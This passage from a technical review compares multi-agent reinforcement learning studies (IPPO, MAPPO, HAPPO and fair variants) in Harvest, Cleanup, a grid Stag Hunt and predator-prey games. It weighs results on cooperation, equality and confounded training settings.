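Another experiment used social value orientation, a method from *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020). Each agent receives its own reward, minus a penalty when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own differs from a target. Agents with the most altruistic target earned 1,411 in Cleanup, more than with a common reward. In open Harvest they earned 255, compared with 420, although they left more apples on the map (38 against 24). They had learned to leave apples for others, but nobody ate those apples.

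### Shared networks and centralised critics

The IPPO agents in those tests shared one network. With separate networks, the learning curves for own and common rewards were essentially the same as with the shared one, and so was the training time. A shared network doesn't make selfish agents cooperate, because each agent's data still pushes the network towards actions that benefit the agent that took them. Sharing matters more when agents need different roles, as in some of the cooperative tests.

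MAPPO agents maximised the common reward, so they are best compared with IPPO agents trained on a common reward. MAPPO did well in Cleanup but trained less steadily, and it earned less than IPPO in gift refinement and the partnership version of Harvest. Guo and colleagues attribute its instability to the centralised critic, which has to learn from all the agents' observations. But in their published Cleanup settings, MAPPO uses 400 environment steps per update and IPPO uses 256,000, and MAPPO's learning rate is twice as high. Much smaller batches could also explain the unstable training, so the results are weak evidence about the critic's effect.

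### When a higher total means less equality

The SocialJax experiments did not measure equality between agents. Zhabinets's (2022) master's thesis, *Balancing of personal and group goals for agents using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured it in smaller versions of Harvest and Cleanup with three agents. Zhabinets ran only PPO, as three separate learners or as one network controlling all three agents, for 80 million steps per run.

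| Game | Learners | Reward maximised | Berries at peak | Berries at the end | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Separate | Own | 539 | 526 | 0.56 |
| Cleanup | Separate | Total | 1,012 | 901 | 1.36 |
| Cleanup | One network | Total | 631 | 612 | 1.73 |
| Harvest | Separate | Own | 424 | 206 | 0.09 |
| Harvest | Separate | Total | 454 | 296 | 0.26 |
| Harvest | One network | Total | 290 | 275 | 0.23 |

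In Cleanup, training separate learners on the total reward instead of their own rewards raised their harvest by 71% but divided it much less equally. One agent only cleaned, one only ate, and one did both. When the agents shared a single network, two cleaned and the third ate every berry. The own-reward figure is the best of three runs with very different results, so it probably overstates IPPO's performance.

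A penalty for getting ahead reduced the inequality. An agent that had eaten clearly more than the others' average lost half the reward for its next berry. With this penalty, separate learners maximising the total in Cleanup ate 604 berries, with a coefficient of variation of 0.10. They ate a third fewer berries than without the penalty, but more than when each agent maximised its own reward, and they shared them far more equally. In Harvest, the penalty cut the coefficient from 0.26 to 0.04 and left the total almost unchanged, at 291.

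In Harvest, agents trained separately on their own rewards improved at first, then lost about half of their peak harvest as they learned to eat faster and exhaust the field. The independent actor-critic agents in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also peaked early and then declined. A short training run can therefore make selfish agents look more sustainable than they would after longer training.

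IPPO with own rewards earned nothing in Guo and colleagues' seven-agent Cleanup but did reasonably well in the thesis, perhaps because the two versions need different numbers of cleaners. In the thesis, one part-time cleaner kept berries growing for three agents, so that agent could profit from its own work. In the seven-agent version, apples need at least three cleaners to grow, so an agent that starts cleaning alone gains nothing.

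### A Stag Hunt on a grid

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a game's environment can change what IPPO learns when the payoffs stay the same. Two agents, a stag and two plants occupy a 5-by-5 grid. If the agents reach the stag's tile together, each earns 25. An agent that reaches it alone loses 1, and an agent that reaches a plant earns 2. An episode ends once both agents have received a reward.

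Each agent saw the whole grid, had its own network and maximised its own reward. The eight versions of the game differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random. Yasir and colleagues trained five pairs in each version, for 4 million steps per pair.

In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, where the stag moved at random, the pair's combined reward rarely rose above 4, which is what two foragers earn. But adding randomness did not always hurt. When the stag moved at random and the agents started in fixed places, the pairs failed if the stag also started in a fixed place but succeeded if it started in a random one.

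The agents could do better in the three versions where they had failed. Yasir and colleagues first trained new pairs with no reward for plants and a small penalty for each step, then restored the original rules. These agents kept hunting together and earned much more. The researchers also paired hunters and foragers in every combination. The table shows one player's average reward, and the last column is calculated from the other four.

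| Version (agents' start, stag's start) | Both hunt | Hunts alone | Forages while the partner hunts | Both forage | Hunting pays if the partner hunts more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, fixed | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10% of the time |
| Random, fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14% of the time |
| Random, random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19% of the time |

Yasir and colleagues call mutual foraging the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that term usually means the equilibrium whose action is the better reply to a partner choosing at random, which here is hunting. The risk in the payoffs is therefore a weak explanation for the failure. A likelier explanation is that hunting is harder to learn, because two untrained agents rarely meet on the tile of a wandering stag and so collect the reward for plants long before they discover the reward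 for hunting together.

In a control experiment, a single PPO policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward fell short in the same three versions. This is further evidence against a conflict of interest, and it means that neither independent learning nor each agent maximising its own reward can be the whole cause.

Training IPPO for longer, up to 48 million steps, and searching over its settings did not help either. But every run in the search used 30 passes over each batch and a clipping range of at least 0.2. These settings are more aggressive than those that worked best for MAPPO in StarCraft, so gentler updates might have changed the result.

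### Teams with opponents

*Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2022) compared independent and multi-agent methods on seven games, using default settings and five seeds. In its two mixed games, teammates receive the same reward and face an opponent, so the conflict is between teams. Each method learned both sides. All agents had separate networks, and MAPPO trained a separate centralised critic for each agent, so every method maximised each agent's own reward.

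In Simple Tag, three slow predators chase a faster prey. In Simple Adversary, two cooperating agents know where a target is and must reach it without revealing its location to an adversary. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Method | Simple Tag: predator | Simple Tag: prey | Simple Adversary: cooperating agent | Simple Adversary: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 2.5 | −47.0 | 34.2 | −52.7 |
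| Independent deep Q-learning | 3.2 | −4.9 | 7.6 | −18.2 |
| MADDPG | 4.4 | −8.1 | 7.2 | −15.6 |
| MAPPO | 13.4 | −20.8 | 9.1 | −24.9 |
| MAPPO with memory | 14.0 | −16.4 | 10.8 | −29.4 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that independent agents failed to cooperate. The Simple Tag results fit that conclusion, since MAPPO's predators scored about five times as high as PPO's. In Simple Adversary, however, PPO's cooperating agents had by far the best score.

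That score probably comes from a weak opponent. The cooperating agents earn more when the adversary is farther from the target and when their own nearest agent is closer to it. If their reward is the first distance minus the second, PPO's cooperating agents stayed farther from the target (18.5 in total) than MAPPO's (15.8) or the deep Q-learners (10.6), and scored higher only because their adversary was also farther away. The predators' gains match only a small part of the reward that PPO's prey lost, so most of that loss must come from the penalty for leaving the playing area.

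Scores from agents trained against opponents using the same method don't show which method is better. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having the methods play each other in three two-player Atari games. PPO won 68%, 36% and 52% of its games, MAPPO 64%, 40% and 66%, and deep Q-learning 94%, 88% and 70%. The researchers note that PPO may have done worse because its settings weren't tuned.

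### HAPPO in Harvest and Cleanup

None of these four studies tested HAPPO or HAA2C, perhaps partly because both methods were designed for shared rewards. *Proximal Policy Optimization Family*, a documentation page for the widely used code library MARLlib, lists IPPO for cooperative, collaborative, competitive and mixed games, but describes HAPPO as a method for cooperative and collaborative ones.

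The closest test is in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, where the researchers ran HAPPO in both Harvest and Cleanup. Their HAPPO agents maximised the sum of all the agents' rewards, and there was no IPPO baseline. The study also introduces a fairer version of HAPPO, in which all agents maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_\alpha(\nu + V_i)\right], \qquad U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

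where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return from the starting state, $\nu$ is a small positive constant, and $U_1(x) = \ln x$. With $\alpha = 0$ the objective is the plain sum. As $\alpha$ grows, it depends more and more on the worst-off agent.

The α-fair objective can rank returns of 4 and 4 above returns of 10 and 0, even though the plain sum is higher for 10 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\nu = 0.1$, as in the experiments, the equal outcome scores 2.82 and the unequal one 0.01. All agents still share one objective, so the researchers can extend HAPPO's guarantees for exact updates to it. The proof assumes positive rewards and full observability.

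The researchers compared plain HAPPO and HATRPO with fair versions of both, at $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They also included a version of MAPPO with a fair objective from Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. In Harvest, the fair versions of HAPPO and HATRPO collected slightly more apples than the plain ones and had lower Gini indices. In Cleanup, they were also fairer but collected only marginally more apples. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 made training unstable because the updates depended mainly on the weakest learners.

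Fair MAPPO, which updates all agents simultaneously, collected more apples than fair HAPPO in Harvest, though fair HAPPO divided its apples more equally. In Cleanup, fair MAPPO seemed to do better than the fair sequential methods. The methods had different settings, so these comparisons are weak evidence about update order, but neither suggests that sequential updates raised the group's total.

The study reports these results only as curves. The shaded bands show the highest and lowest values within a moving window of training, so they do not measure variation between runs.

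| Study | Methods that maximised own rewards | Methods that maximised a common objective | Equality measure | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | IPPO | IPPO, MAPPO | None | Standard deviations, number of runs unclear |
| Zhabinets | Separate PPO | Separate PPO, single-network PPO | Coefficient of variation | Large in Cleanup with own rewards |
| Yasir and colleagues | IPPO | Single-policy PPO | None | Five runs |
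| Lee and colleagues | Independent PPO, MAPPO and others | None in the mixed games | None | Five seeds |
| *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* | None | HAPPO, HATRPO, fair variants, fair MAPPO | Gini index | Not shown |

None of the five studies therefore compares HAPPO or HAA2C with IPPO in a controlled experiment on a mixed-motive game, either with own rewards or with a common one. IPPO's scores in SocialJax can't serve as the missing baseline in the HAPPO study, even though both use games from the same library. The HAPPO experiments used episodes of 500 steps, whereas the published IPPO settings for Cleanup use 1,000, and the number of apples agents can collect depends on episode length.
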